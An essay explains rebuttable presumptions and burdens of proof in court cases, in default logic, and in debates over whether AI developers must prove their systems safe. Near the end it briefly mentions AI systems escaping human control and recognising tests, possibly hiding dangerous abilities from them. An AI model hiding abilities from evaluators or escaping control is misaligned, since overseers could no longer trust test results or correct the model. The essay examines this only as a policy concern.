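# Rebuttable presumptions and the burden of proof in law, default reasoning and AI risk

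## How a rebuttable presumption works in court

Under a rebuttable presumption, once a party has shown one fact, the court must accept a second fact until the other side produces enough evidence against it. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Both rules developed in trial law. Logicians and computer scientists have since built formal systems around the same pattern of reasoning. Much of the current dispute about AI risk also concerns the burden of proof, namely whether developers must show that their systems are safe or others must show that they are dangerous.

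The standard example is a posted letter. A sender may have to prove in court that a letter reached its addressee when nobody saw it arrive. If she proves that she addressed it properly, stamped it and posted it, American courts presume that it arrived. Posting is the *basic fact*, which she has to prove, and arrival is the *presumed fact*, which the court then accepts by default. Thompson (1976), in *Presumptions and the New Rules of Evidence in Minnesota*, attributes the rule to the difficulty of proving delivery and the high probability that the post office delivered the letter.

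Lisa Lupyan, an instructor at Corinthian Colleges, went on leave in December 2007. The company dismissed her the following April, in part because she had not returned within the twelve weeks protected by the Family and Medical Leave Act. It said it had mailed her a letter explaining that her leave fell under the Act, but she swore she never received it. Chief Judge McKee (2014) recounts in *Lisa Lupyan v. Corinthian Colleges Inc, et al* that the company had no receipt or tracking number. It relied on sworn statements about its mailing practices from two employees, one of whom said she had put the letter in the outgoing bin herself. Both signed their statements nearly four years after the alleged mailing. The trial judge applied the presumption that a mailed letter is received, found that Lupyan had received hers, and gave the company judgment without a trial.

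Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring some evidence on a point or lose that point without any further weighing of evidence. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker to the required degree, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence falls short. The required degree, called the *standard of proof*, is "more likely than not" in ordinary civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. The sender of the letter starts with both burdens on the question of arrival. She meets her burden of production by proving that she posted it, and the presumption then places a burden of production on the addressee. If he offers no evidence, the judge decides the point for the sender without leaving it to the jury.

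The party contesting the presumption does not need to offer much evidence. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) notes that some authorities require no more than a "scintilla" at this stage. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* requires evidence from which reasonable minds could conclude that the presumed fact does not exist.

A party can also face a *tactical burden*, which no rule assigns: the practical need to answer because they would probably lose if the evidence stopped there. If the addressee has denied receiving the letter and the sender then calls a neighbour who saw him open it, the addressee is not obliged to reply, but he would be unwise to stay silent.

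A presumption differs from a permitted inference in its legal force. A jury may infer from the posting of a letter that it arrived, but may also decline to, even if the addressee says nothing. Broadfoot, in *Presumptions Under Arizona Law* (1993), describes a presumption as an inference to which the law has attached a consequence. A conclusive presumption also shuts out contrary evidence. If posting conclusively proved arrival, courts would in effect require only that the sender post the notice, not that the addressee receive it. In an 1884 decision that McKee quotes, the US Supreme Court declined to go that far, writing that the presumption about mail "is not a conclusive presumption of law".

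### When contrary evidence appears

Suppose the addressee swears that the letter never came. American lawyers have argued for more than a century over what is then left of the presumption, and the two main positions come from two Harvard professors. Justice Sullivan (2006) explains both clearly in *Richard & Gail Schultz v. Ford Motor Company*. James Bradley Thayer, writing in the 1890s, held that a presumption only forces the opponent to produce evidence. Once the opponent has done so, the presumption disappears, and the jury weighs the evidence with the burden of persuasion still on the sender. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. Edmund Morgan, a generation later, wanted the presumption to shift the burden of persuasion as well, so that the addressee would have to convince the jury that the letter did not arrive.

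Lupyan won her appeal on Thayer's view. McKee held that her sworn denial was enough to remove the presumption, so a jury had to decide whom to believe. He reasoned that certified mail supports a strong presumption because it leaves a receipt, while ordinary mail supports a weak one. He also thought it unfair to require more than a denial, because a company can log its incoming post but a private person has hardly any other way to show that a letter never came.

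Morgan objected that a denial nobody believes has the same effect. Broadfoot illustrates the objection with *McIver v. Schwartz*, a Rhode Island case about a car that had damaged the plaintiff's property. The defendant owned the car and his employee was driving it, which raised a presumption that the employee was driving with permission and in the course of his work. Only the defendant testified otherwise, and neither the judge nor the jury believed him. But the defendant pointed out that, on Thayer's theory, his testimony had still destroyed the presumption. The plaintiff had no other evidence, and so had no case to put to a jury without it.

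The original draft of the US Federal Rules of Evidence followed Morgan's view. The notes printed with the *Rules of Evidence* reject the bursting bubble because it gives presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect, and the proposed Rule 301 required the opponent to prove that the presumed fact was probably false. The Supreme Court approved the draft, but Congress insisted on passing the rules itself. The House of Representatives tried a compromise in which the burden of persuasion would not shift, but the presumption would count as evidence for the jury to weigh. The Senate committee objected that this asks jurors to weigh a rule of law against sworn testimony. It quoted the judges' own committees: "Presumptions are not evidence, but ways of dealing with evidence." It added that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 years of trouble with it.

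The Senate's version became law in 1975. It requires the party opposing the presumption to produce evidence, but leaves the burden of persuasion where it was. This is close to Thayer's view, except that the posting is still evidence after the addressee denies receiving the letter. The judge may no longer tell jurors that they may *presume* the letter arrived because it was posted, but may still tell them that they may *infer* it. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes keeps this rule in the comment to that state's version.

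Thompson thought the enacted rule was the most workable of the three. His best example is an addressee who disputes both that the letter was posted and that it arrived. Under the drafters' version, the judge would have to explain that the sender bears the burden of persuasion on posting, and also on arrival unless the jury finds that she posted the letter, in which case the burden on arrival passes to the addressee. Thompson doubted that jurors would follow this. Under the enacted rule, the presumption has disappeared and the judge need not mention it. He conceded that the policies behind a presumption may disappear from the case with it.

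Indiana tried to preserve some of that policy. Its rule follows Thayer on the burdens but adds that a presumption has "continuing effect even though contrary evidence is received", wording that remains in Indiana Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (2014). The meaning of this phrase was unclear until Richard Schultz sued Ford. His Explorer had rolled over on an icy road and the roof had collapsed, leaving him quadriplegic. An Indiana statute presumes that a product is not defective if it met the applicable government standards, and the trial judge told the jury about this presumption although Schultz had produced evidence of a defect. The jury found for Ford. Sullivan, writing for the state's supreme court, held that "continuing effect" means the judge may instruct jurors that they may infer the presumed fact from the basic one.

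Indiana's rule differs only slightly from the federal rule, since a federal judge may also comment on what the basic fact tends to show, as Sullivan observed. Indiana, though, includes the permission in its rule on presumptions.

### The letter in numbers

Let *p* be the probability of arrival that the jury settles on after hearing all the evidence, including the evidence of posting. The standard is "more likely than not". On Thayer's view the sender has to persuade the jury, so she wins only if *p* is above 50%, while on Morgan's view the addressee has to persuade it, so he wins only if *p* is below 50%. The two views therefore give different verdicts only when *p* is exactly 50%, in which case the sender loses under Thayer's view and wins under Morgan's.

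A jury at exactly 50% is less unusual than it sounds if the figure represents jurors who have heard both sides and cannot decide between them. The arithmetic also covers only cases that reach a jury, and in *McIver* the dispute was over whether the plaintiff's case should have reached one. Still, in a civil trial that runs its full course, who bears the burden of persuasion matters less often than the heated argument over it suggests.

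Who bears the burden matters far more when the standard of proof is high. The party with the burden has to exceed some standard, *s*. If the sender has the burden, she wins if *p* is above *s*. If the addressee has it, the sender wins unless 1 − *p* is above *s*. Moving the burden therefore changes the winner whenever *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. If *s* is 50%, that range is a single point. If *s* is 90%, it runs from 10% to 90%, which covers most questions that people dispute.

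### Two burdens on one issue

Criminal law uses a high standard of proof, and the two burdens can fall on different parties. Prakken and Sartor work through a murder trial in which the defendant pleads self-defence. The prosecution has to produce evidence of a killing and of intent. It does not have to anticipate every excuse, so the defence bears the burden of production on self-defence. If the defendant offers no evidence of it, the issue never arises. Once he offers some, the prosecution has to persuade the court beyond reasonable doubt that he did not act in self-defence.

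In civil disputes between private parties, the same side usually bears both burdens. Someone who admits signing a contract but says she was insane at the time must produce evidence of her insanity and persuade the court of it. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses, whereas the murder defendant with evenly balanced evidence of self-defence is acquitted.

The defendant may be acquitted on much less than that. Courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt, but *The dynamics of reasonable doubt* (Scurich, 2012) derives one from the jurist William Blackstone's maxim, read as saying that ten wrongful acquittals are as bad as one wrongful conviction. If *g* is the probability of guilt, convicting has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *g*) and acquitting has an expected loss of *g*. Conviction is the better choice only when *g* is above 10/11, or about 91%. Suppose a jury is certain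 of the killing and the intent but thinks there is a 20% chance that the defendant acted in self-defence. The probability of guilt is then 80%, so the jury should acquit. If the defendant bore the burden of persuasion on self-defence, even on the civil standard, a 20% chance would not be enough and the jury would convict him.

In practice, jurors may not keep the threshold for conviction fixed. In three studies, Scurich found that mock jurors' implicit threshold fell when a piece of evidence made guilt seem more likely and rose when it made guilt seem less likely.

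During the trial, only the tactical burden moves back and forth. After the defendant presents evidence of self-defence, the prosecution has to ask whether it would lose if the trial ended there. If so, it should call a witness, and if the witness is convincing, the defendant faces the same question. The burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution throughout. The burden of production on self-defence doesn't shift either, because it dropped out of the case once the defendant met it. Prakken and Sartor think that people who describe that burden as shifting have confused it with the tactical one.

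### Whether jurors presume innocence

The presumption of innocence fits this scheme awkwardly because, unlike the presumption about the letter, it applies from the start, without a basic fact to trigger it. *Putting the ‘presumption’ back in the ‘presumption of innocence’* reports that many criminal law theorists therefore deny that it is a presumption at all. The paper argues against them by drawing on philosophy and argumentation theory, where the presumption of innocence is the textbook example of a default.

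It is also unclear what a juror who presumes innocence should believe about the defendant's guilt. If the juror starts with a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of guilt before the evidence by how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. One American court concluded that Bayes' rule was incompatible with the presumption of innocence. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) argues in response that a trial presupposes that guilt is possible, and reports Judge Richard Posner's alternative, a starting probability of one half. Evidence ten times likelier under guilt than under innocence would then raise the probability to Blackstone's 10/11. *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior* (Laudan, 2013) rejects treating the presumption as a starting probability. It argues that the instruction concerns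 what has been proved, so a juror can follow it without holding any particular view about whether the defendant did it.

Mock jurors are closer to Posner's view. Fishel (2023), in *How solid is the foundation?*, told jury-eligible people only the crime and the names of the defendant and victim. They generally agreed that the presumption means treating the defendant as 100% innocent, but they mostly rated his innocence at 50%.

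Scurich and John (2017), in *Jurors' Presumption of Innocence*, tested whether jurors treat official suspicion as evidence, which the presumption of innocence forbids. Before hearing any trial evidence, jurors judged how likely a suspect was to be guilty when the police had only named him, when a detective had referred the case to the district attorney, or when he had been formally charged. They thought him significantly more likely to be guilty after the referral and after the charge than when the police had only named him. A judge's instruction to presume innocence lowered their estimates.

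On Laudan's reading, the higher estimates don't necessarily break any rule, because a juror can suspect a defendant and still require the prosecution to prove its case. But Scurich and John also found that what jurors believed before hearing the evidence predicted their verdicts, even after controlling for what they believed afterwards. That result is harder to explain if jurors judge only the proof.

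## How to draw a default conclusion and withdraw it

A court that presumes a posted letter arrived may have to withdraw that conclusion when the addressee denies receiving it, even though the fact it relied on, that the sender posted the letter, is still true. Ordinary deductive logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls this property monotony. For example, the premises "every posted letter arrives" and "the sender posted this letter" imply that this letter arrived. Adding the premise "this letter never arrived" doesn't remove that conclusion. It produces a contradiction, so someone has to reject one of the premises.

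Writing the exceptions into a default rule does not make it workable, as Antoniou (1998) explains in *A tutorial on default reasoning*. A lecturer usually takes the bus to work, but not if the drivers are on strike. He could adopt the rule "if I have to go to work and there is no strike, I take the bus". But he would also avoid the bus if he were late or the streets were icy, and he cannot list every such obstacle. Even with a complete list, he could not use the rule until he had established that every obstacle was absent. Ringing news agencies to check would take all morning, and he would miss his lecture and lose his job. A court would have the same problem if it had to rule out theft, fire and misdelivery before accepting that a letter arrived.

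### Reiter's default rule

The lecturer needs a rule he can use before he has checked for exceptions. Reiter (1979) built a logic from such rules in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* and described their conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn.

A default rule has three parts. The *prerequisite* is what someone must already know before using the rule. The *justification* is what must be consistent with everything they know. The *consequent* is the conclusion they may then draw. The usual notation is:

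prerequisite : justification / consequent

The name "justification" is confusing, because a justification only has to be free of contradiction. It is not evidence for the conclusion, and nobody has to prove it.

For the letter, the rule is "posted : arrived / arrived". The basic fact is the prerequisite, and the presumed fact is both the justification and the consequent. Antoniou writes the presumption of innocence in the same form:

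accused(X) : innocent(X) / innocent(X)

The prerequisite is true of every defendant, so the defence has nothing to prove before relying on the rule. Antoniou calls the use of this rule "no-risk" reasoning. People adopt most defaults because the conclusion is usually true, but they adopt a no-risk default even if its conclusion is not the most probable one, because wrongly assuming the opposite could be disastrous.

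Suppose a court knows only that Ann is accused of theft. It applies the rule in three steps:

1. It checks the prerequisite. Ann is accused, so the condition holds.
2. It checks whether "Ann is not innocent" follows from anything it knows. It does not.
3. It concludes that Ann is innocent, and may use that conclusion in further reasoning.

Later the prosecution proves that Ann took the money. The court starts again with this fact added. Ann is still accused, but "Ann is not innocent" now follows from what the court knows, so the second step fails. The court loses its grounds for concluding that she is innocent and for anything it inferred from her innocence. The rule has not changed and will apply to the next defendant.

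The rule does not specify how much evidence it takes to prove guilt. Testimony that someone saw Ann take the money is consistent with her innocence, since the witness could be lying. The court needs a further rule for inferring guilt from testimony, and that rule should include the standard of proof.

The justification can also contain more than the consequent. Antoniou considers the default that adults typically have jobs, which should not apply to people who dropped out of high school. If "did not drop out" were part of the prerequisite, anyone using the rule would first have to establish it for each adult. As part of the justification, it matters only when someone knows that the person did drop out. In the case of the contract signed by someone who says she was insane, her sanity likewise belongs in the justification rather than the prerequisite. A condition's place in the rule therefore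 determines who has to produce evidence about it.

### Rebutting and undercutting

Contrary evidence can defeat a default conclusion in two ways. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates both with swans. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells him that some are not. This is *rebutting* evidence, because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, whom he considers very reliable, tells him that Herbert is incompetent. This is *undercutting* evidence, because it shows that Herbert's word does not support his claim. It is not a reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident. But Herbert's word no longer counts against the original conclusion, so that conclusion stands again.

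Cross-examination is largely undercutting. Prakken and Sartor list three questions that can undercut a witness's testimony: whether she is truthful, whether her senses worked properly and whether her memory does. In their murder trial example, a prosecution witness says that the defendant had time to run away, which suggests that his life was not in danger. The defence then shows that the witness was a friend of the victim. This removes the reason for thinking that the defendant had time to run, without proving that he didn't, and leaves the defendant's earlier evidence of a threat unanswered again. That is enough for the defence because the prosecution bears the burden of persuasion.

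According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Reiter's logic cannot represent undercutting. That is true of a default like the one for the letter, where only proof that the letter did not arrive blocks the conclusion. But Prakken and Sartor name each legal rule and add the assumption that no exception to it applies. A default can represent undercutting if its justification includes the same assumption, because undercutting evidence is then evidence of an exception.

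### A house sale between spouses

Prakken and Sartor build formal models of legal reasoning, and their most useful example for presumptions is a tax dispute. Italian law, as they describe it, presumes for tax purposes that a sale of real estate between spouses is a gift. The tax on gifts is higher than the tax on sales. In Prakken and Sartor's *More on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof*, John signs a contract to sell a house to his wife Mary, and the tax office claims that he gave it to her. The dispute involves four rules:

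- The presumption: if spouses sign a contract of sale, the transfer is a gift.
- The cheque rule: if Mary paid the full price, the transfer was not a gift, and the presumption does not apply.
- The refund rule: if John returned the money, the transfer was a gift.
- The marriage rule: married people mostly give each other things instead of selling them, so the transfer was probably a gift.

Only the presumption comes from the law. The other rules are generalisations about how people behave.

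The tax office first proves that John and Mary are married and signed the contract. The presumption applies and nothing contradicts it, so the transfer counts as a gift. John then produces a cheque from Mary for the full price. The cheque rebuts the claim of a gift and also makes the presumption inapplicable. If we leave the marriage rule aside for now, the court should conclude that John sold the house.

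The tax office can answer only with evidence about what happened, such as proof that John gave Mary her money back. The refund rule then supports a gift and the cheque rule supports a sale, so the court has to decide which evidence is stronger, without counting the presumption.

Prakken and Sartor argue that it makes no sense to weigh the presumption against the cheque, because a legal presumption does not express knowledge about the world and so has no evidential strength to compare. But they require the cheque to be good enough to support John's case if the court knew nothing else. If the judge decides that the cheque proves nothing, perhaps because it looks forged, the presumption applies again.

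The marriage rule remains valid despite the cheque. John and Mary's marriage triggered the presumption and was also ordinary evidence that they did not really intend a sale. The cheque removes only the presumption, so the court may still weigh the everyday habits of married couples against the cheque, or add them to the evidence of the refund.

This helps with the old American dispute over what remains of a presumption once there is evidence against it. Prakken and Sartor suggest that when courts have told jurors to weigh a presumption against the evidence, the jurors were often weighing the regularity behind it instead. Indiana's rule fits this reading. In Schultz's case against Ford, the regularity would be that cars meeting government standards are less often defective.

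Some presumptions are not based on any such regularity. Prakken and Sartor give the example of the presumption of innocence, since most people accused of crimes are guilty. Once the prosecution has proved guilt, there is no general fact about defendants to weigh against that proof.

### When defaults conflict

Defaults often support opposite conclusions, as the cheque and the refund do. Sometimes one rule is more specific than the other. Under Dutch law, as Prakken and Sartor describe it, people under 18 are minors, but married people under 18 are not. Both rules apply to a married 17-year-old, and the one about marriage takes priority. If the general rule took priority, the rule about marriage would never affect anyone.

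Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, treats the preference for specific rules as inherent in default reasoning, because people want to use general knowledge only when nothing more specific applies. Reiter's original logic does not include this preference. Later versions let users rank the rules, so that a specific rule can override a general one, or a federal law can override a state law. Pollock rejects the preference as a general principle and accepts it only for certain statistical generalisations.

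Often neither of two conflicting rules is more specific than the other. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists, and Republicans typically are not. In Reiter's logic this produces two *extensions*, which are sets of conclusions that someone could consistently reach by applying the defaults as far as they go. Nixon is a pacifist in one and not in the other. A cautious reasoner accepts only what appears in every extension, and so has no opinion about Nixon's pacifism. A bolder reasoner accepts anything that appears in at least one. Antoniou recommends caution for definite advice, such as whether a regulation applies, and boldness for a lawyer preparing a case, who wants to know whether a claim can be supported at all.

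A court still has to decide how much tax John owes, so it relies on the burden of persuasion. In Prakken and Sartor's model, the party who bears the burden needs an argument that defeats the other side's argument without being defeated by it. Otherwise, the opponent wins. The standard of proof sets how much stronger an argument must be to win in this way. It must be slightly stronger in a civil case and very much stronger in a criminal one. If the cheque and the refund are equally convincing, the tax office loses if it had to prove a gift, and John loses if he had to prove a sale.

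Prakken and Sartor give a medical example in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*. A patient sues a doctor for negligence, and the evidence is evenly balanced. If the patient must prove negligence, the question stays undecided and the claim fails. If the doctor must prove that he was careful, as they say Italian law requires, the court must treat him as negligent and the patient wins.

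Caution does not help if the logic produces only one extension and that extension is wrong. Antoniou gives an example that he credits to Poole. A robot has two arms, and by default an arm is usable unless it is broken. Its operator knows that one arm is broken, but not which. Nothing she knows implies that the left arm is broken, so she concludes that it is usable. She concludes the same about the right arm for the same reason, and so relies on both arms even though she knows that one is broken.

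The mistake arises because Reiter's logic checks each justification separately. To conclude that the left arm was usable, the operator assumed that it was not broken, but the logic did not keep that assumption. Keeping it would have implied that the right arm was broken, which would have blocked the second default. A later variant, constrained default logic, keeps the assumptions and requires them all to be consistent together. It gives two extensions, each with one usable arm, so a cautious operator does not rely on either arm in particular.

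The repair can rule out sensible choices. Someone packing for a trip may take a sweater in case the weather is bad and a swimsuit in case it is good, but constrained default logic would not allow both because the assumptions contradict each other. Criminal courts also work with assumptions that cannot all be true. If one of two defendants must have fired the shot, a court still presumes each innocent. Checking each default separately is acceptable when each protects against a different mistake, but dangerous when a plan depends on all the conclusions being true together.

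### The objection from probability

Someone who reasoned with probabilities would not have trusted both robot arms. If it is certain that at least one arm is broken, their chances of being broken add up to at least 100%, so at least one arm has a chance of 50% or more. Probabilistic reasoning also needs no special rules for withdrawing a conclusion, because new evidence can lower a probability as well as raise it. So why does anyone need default logic as well?

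Prakken and Sartor reply that much legal reasoning is not about facts. For example, whether a married 17-year-old counts as a minor depends on which rule takes priority, and frequencies cannot settle that. They add that courts seldom have reliable numbers even on questions of fact. Some presumptions also rest on fairness, for instance because one party has better access to the information, and a probability does not capture that reason.

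They concede, however, that most of their account of burdens would still apply if a court calculated the probability of a claim and compared it with a numerical standard of proof. The court would still need legal rules to determine which claims each party has to prove. Their reply is therefore most convincing for presumptions based on fairness or on the consequences of a mistake. It is weaker for the posted letter, because that presumption rests partly on how often the post arrives, and a good estimate of that could replace much of it.

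Logicians have also tried to interpret defaults as probabilities. On one such reading, "birds fly" means that the probability that a bird flies is extremely close to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the defaults people actually use are far less reliable than that. This reading would fit the presumption of innocence even less well.

Pollock goes further and argues that using probabilities would make ordinary reasoning impossible. A pollster interviews 100 people and is 99% sure that she recorded each answer correctly. If errors are independent, the probability that all 100 records are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Pollock thinks it absurd that she could not then report her totals with confidence. But she has probably made at least one mistake, so she should report them as approximate. The robot's operator went wrong by doing what Pollock defends, combining conclusions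 that were each reasonable on their own.

### How much force a presumption keeps

However a court assesses the evidence, it still needs to know what effect a presumption has once the other side has answered it. Prakken and Sartor conclude that this is largely a matter of legal policy. Their model can use the rules already given to represent Thayer's view, on which John only has to answer the presumption. To represent Morgan's view, they add "this was not a gift" to the list of things that John has to prove. Some American courts have required the contrary evidence to be "uncontradicted, clear, convincing and unimpeached". The model can represent this stricter requirement by making John's evidence easier to reject.

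The only position they rule out as irrational is treating the legal presumption itself as evidence, as the House of Representatives' compromise would have done.

The remaining choice depends on what the presumption is for. If a legislature only wants to spare the tax office from proving a gift when the couple offer no evidence of a sale, it can leave the burden of persuasion with the tax office. If it is more worried about couples disguising gifts as sales, it can make John prove that the sale was real, and accept that some honest couples will pay the higher tax because their evidence is only as good as the tax office's.

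## Deciding whether AI developers should bear the burden

In John and Mary's tax dispute, a statute fixed which side had to prove what. Few such rules exist for AI, so someone who says that "the burden of proof is on you" is proposing one. The proposal is complete only if it specifies five things:

- the proposition that someone has to show
- who has to show it
- the standard of proof
- what evidence would rebut it
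- what happens if nobody shows anything

A small change to what must be proved can produce a very different rule. In September 2026, US senators were discussing a bill that would make AI companies prove they had taken reasonable precautions against harm, according to 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story. This proof would concern the company's conduct, not the system, so a company could provide it and still release something dangerous if reasonable precautions would not have caught the danger.

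The last item matters most for a new technology, because at first nobody has much evidence. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft proposal from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The word "only" in the headline suggests that release is the default.

### What to believe and what to do

Arguments about AI risk often confuse the question of who has to support a belief about how dangerous AI is with the question of what to do with a system while nobody knows how dangerous it is. Someone who finds a mushroom she cannot identify should not eat it, but if a friend asks whether it is poisonous, she should say that she doesn't know.

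The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit designed her account of presumptions for decisions. As Godden and Walton (2007) explain in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, she thought presumption rules were "concerned not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them". They apply only when someone has to act, the decision depends on a question of fact, and the person lacks the evidence to answer it. For example, a regulator who must rule on a release needs a presumption about whether the system is safe, but a scientist reviewing the evidence can suspend judgement and report that the question is open.

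Later writers call presumptions of this kind *practical*, in contrast to *cognitive* presumptions, which favour the most plausible answer. The presumption that things are as they look is cognitive. Undercutting evidence can affect the two kinds differently. Someone who believes a wall is red because it looks red loses that reason when she learns that a red light is shining on it. But if a friend tells the forager that her mushroom is poisonous, and she then learns that he knows nothing about mushrooms, she still should not eat it, because her caution never depended on what he said.

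In the same way, showing that a test with alarming results was badly designed removes a reason to believe an AI system is dangerous, but it leaves in place a presumption against release based on the harm a mistake could cause.

### Grounds for placing the burden

Someone who has to decide still needs a reason to decide one way rather than the other, so Ullmann-Margalit required a separate justification for each presumption. Sometimes the justification is that the presumed fact is usually true, as with the posted letter. This reasoning favours the developers of ordinary AI systems, since most software releases do no serious harm. It gives little support to the developers of a system more capable than any before it, because there is no record of similar systems.

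The law can also place a burden on whoever holds the evidence. A patent holder who suspects a rival of using her process usually cannot see inside his factory, so the law may presume that he used it until he shows how he made the product. AI developers are in the rival's position. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that many proposals to shift the burden rest on the same reasoning, that providers know more about their models than regulators do. This is a good reason to make developers produce evidence, but a weaker reason to give them the burden of persuasion, because regulators can also weigh the evidence once they have it.

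Another ground for assigning the burden is that whoever wants to change the existing state of things should justify the change. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop whose textbook on rhetoric Godden and Walton discuss, held that there is a presumption against every change. Critics of AI can use this against developers. Developers can reply with Whately's claim that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders have to prove that it is necessary. Each side can accuse the other of seeking change, since developers change the world and regulators change the law. Godden and Walton object that Whately leaves people with only common sense to decide which of two presumptions is stronger.

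That leaves the harm that mistakes can do, which is also a reason for the presumption of innocence. It is the main argument for the *precautionary principle*, which *Regulating AI* (2026) describes as shifting the burden of proof to those who promote a technology. *Regulating AI* studied reports on AI by US state governments and found that the governments mostly assumed the reverse, that innovation would lead and regulation would follow. They hardly considered slowing or refusing the technology.

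### How sure a regulator should be

The cost of mistakes can be turned into a threshold. Suppose a regulator must either release a system or withhold it. Let *p* be the probability that it is safe, *L1* the loss from releasing an unsafe system and *L2* the loss from withholding a safe one. Releasing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L1*, and withholding has an expected loss of *p* × *L2*. Releasing is better only when

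*p* > *L1* / (*L1* + *L2*)

Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio gave a threshold of 10/11 for conviction. By the same calculation, if releasing an unsafe system is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the probability that a system is safe must reach 99% to justify release. The numbers here and in the next example are illustrative.

Suppose the regulator is 90% sure that a system is safe, which is not enough for her to release it without a test. Safe systems pass the test 95% of the time, and unsafe ones pass 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 855 would be safe and pass, and 20 would be unsafe and pass. A pass therefore raises the probability of safety to 855/875, or 97.7%, which is still below the level she requires for release. If unsafe systems passed only 5% of the time, the probability would be 855/860, or 99.4%, and she could release the system. When a developer reports a pass,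 the most important number to include is an estimate of how often an unsafe system would also pass.

Assigning the burden therefore achieves less than it seems to. "Developers must show that the system is at least 99% likely to be safe" and "critics must show that it is more than 1% likely to be unsafe" give the same verdict for every value of *p*. They differ in who pays for the tests and in what happens if nobody runs any. Critics are at a much greater disadvantage if they must also meet the ordinary civil standard, which requires them to show that the system is more likely than not to be unsafe. The regulator would then have to allow the release of a system with a 49% chance of being unsafe, which makes sense only if releasing an unsafe system is about as bad as blocking a safe one.

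The formula fails if the stakes are infinite. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) argues that even a tiny probability of superintelligence, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", counts against the sceptics. If *L1* is infinite, the threshold is 100% and no realistic evidence could justify a release. But Yampolskiy also suggests that a safe superintelligence could solve humanity's other existential threats. By the same reasoning, *L2* is also infinite, and the formula gives no answer.

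### The case for putting it on developers

Yampolskiy thought the burden should fall on AI developers because it falls on the makers of any other product. The argument became more specific in 2023, when companies began to promise safeguards that would depend on tests for dangerous abilities. In *Taking control*, a revision of his 2023 paper with Akash Wasil, Miotti (2025) objects that such policies presume a model is safe until an auditor shows otherwise. To justify that presumption, the tests would have to cover every dangerous ability and scenario, and nobody has a complete list of either. Miotti adds that waiting for clear evidence of danger is self-defeating if the danger is human extinction.

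Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, turned this complaint into a proposal. A regulator would choose categories of risk and set an acceptable limit for each. A developer would have to present evidence that its activities keep each risk below its limit. The evidence could come from the model's behaviour, its internal workings or its training, and from the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. Their precedents include nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years.

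Wasil and colleagues suggest, as illustrations, limits of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 on the chance of an unprecedented concentration of power. Under the formula above, the first limit makes sense if releasing an unsafe system is about 100,000 times as bad as withholding a safe one. That ratio is plausible for an event that could kill everyone.

The proposal limits the risk but doesn't specify how sure the regulator must be that a developer meets the limit. This omission matters because the limits are so small. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer's safety argument contains a serious error, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if it did. This possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. Nuclear engineers can check their estimates against decades of reactor operation and component failures, but AI developers have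 no comparable record for a loss of control.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave developers of general-purpose AI the highest responsibility for addressing most risks. But a developer can be responsible for reducing a risk without having to prove to anyone that a system is safe before proceeding.

The best-known recent statement goes further than affirmative safety. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the proposed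 ban was global and not a temporary pause.

Under the statement, the ban clearly stays if nobody offers any evidence. Its standard is unusual because no developer can create a scientific consensus alone. Public buy-in is a matter of consent to a risk rather than evidence of safety, and people could reasonably refuse even a small risk.

### Objections and replies

Critics of these proposals say that demanding proof of safety amounts to a ban. Yampolskiy largely concedes this. He compares proving that an advanced AI system is safe to proving that a pit bull is safe for everyone, which he calls impractical. Supporters of affirmative safety can reply that they ask for low risk, not certainty.

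That reply is less reassuring at a limit of 1 in 100,000. A regulator who starts at 90% could reach that limit with one test only if unsafe systems passed it less than about once in 11,700 attempts. Four passes on the better of the two tests above would also be enough, but only if the tests were independent. A system that hides a dangerous ability from one test may well hide it from the next, and Wasil and colleagues note that AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. They also wrote in 2024 that research on how models work internally had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

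For the most dangerous systems, then, the requirement could work as a ban until the evidence improves. Miotti openly accepts a ban and would prohibit training above a set amount of computing power outside a single international institution. He would also require evidence of safety from companies training somewhat below that amount. The objection that the requirement amounts to a ban fairly describes such a policy, but it is not yet a reason to reject it. It does count against anyone who presents the requirement as ordinary product regulation.

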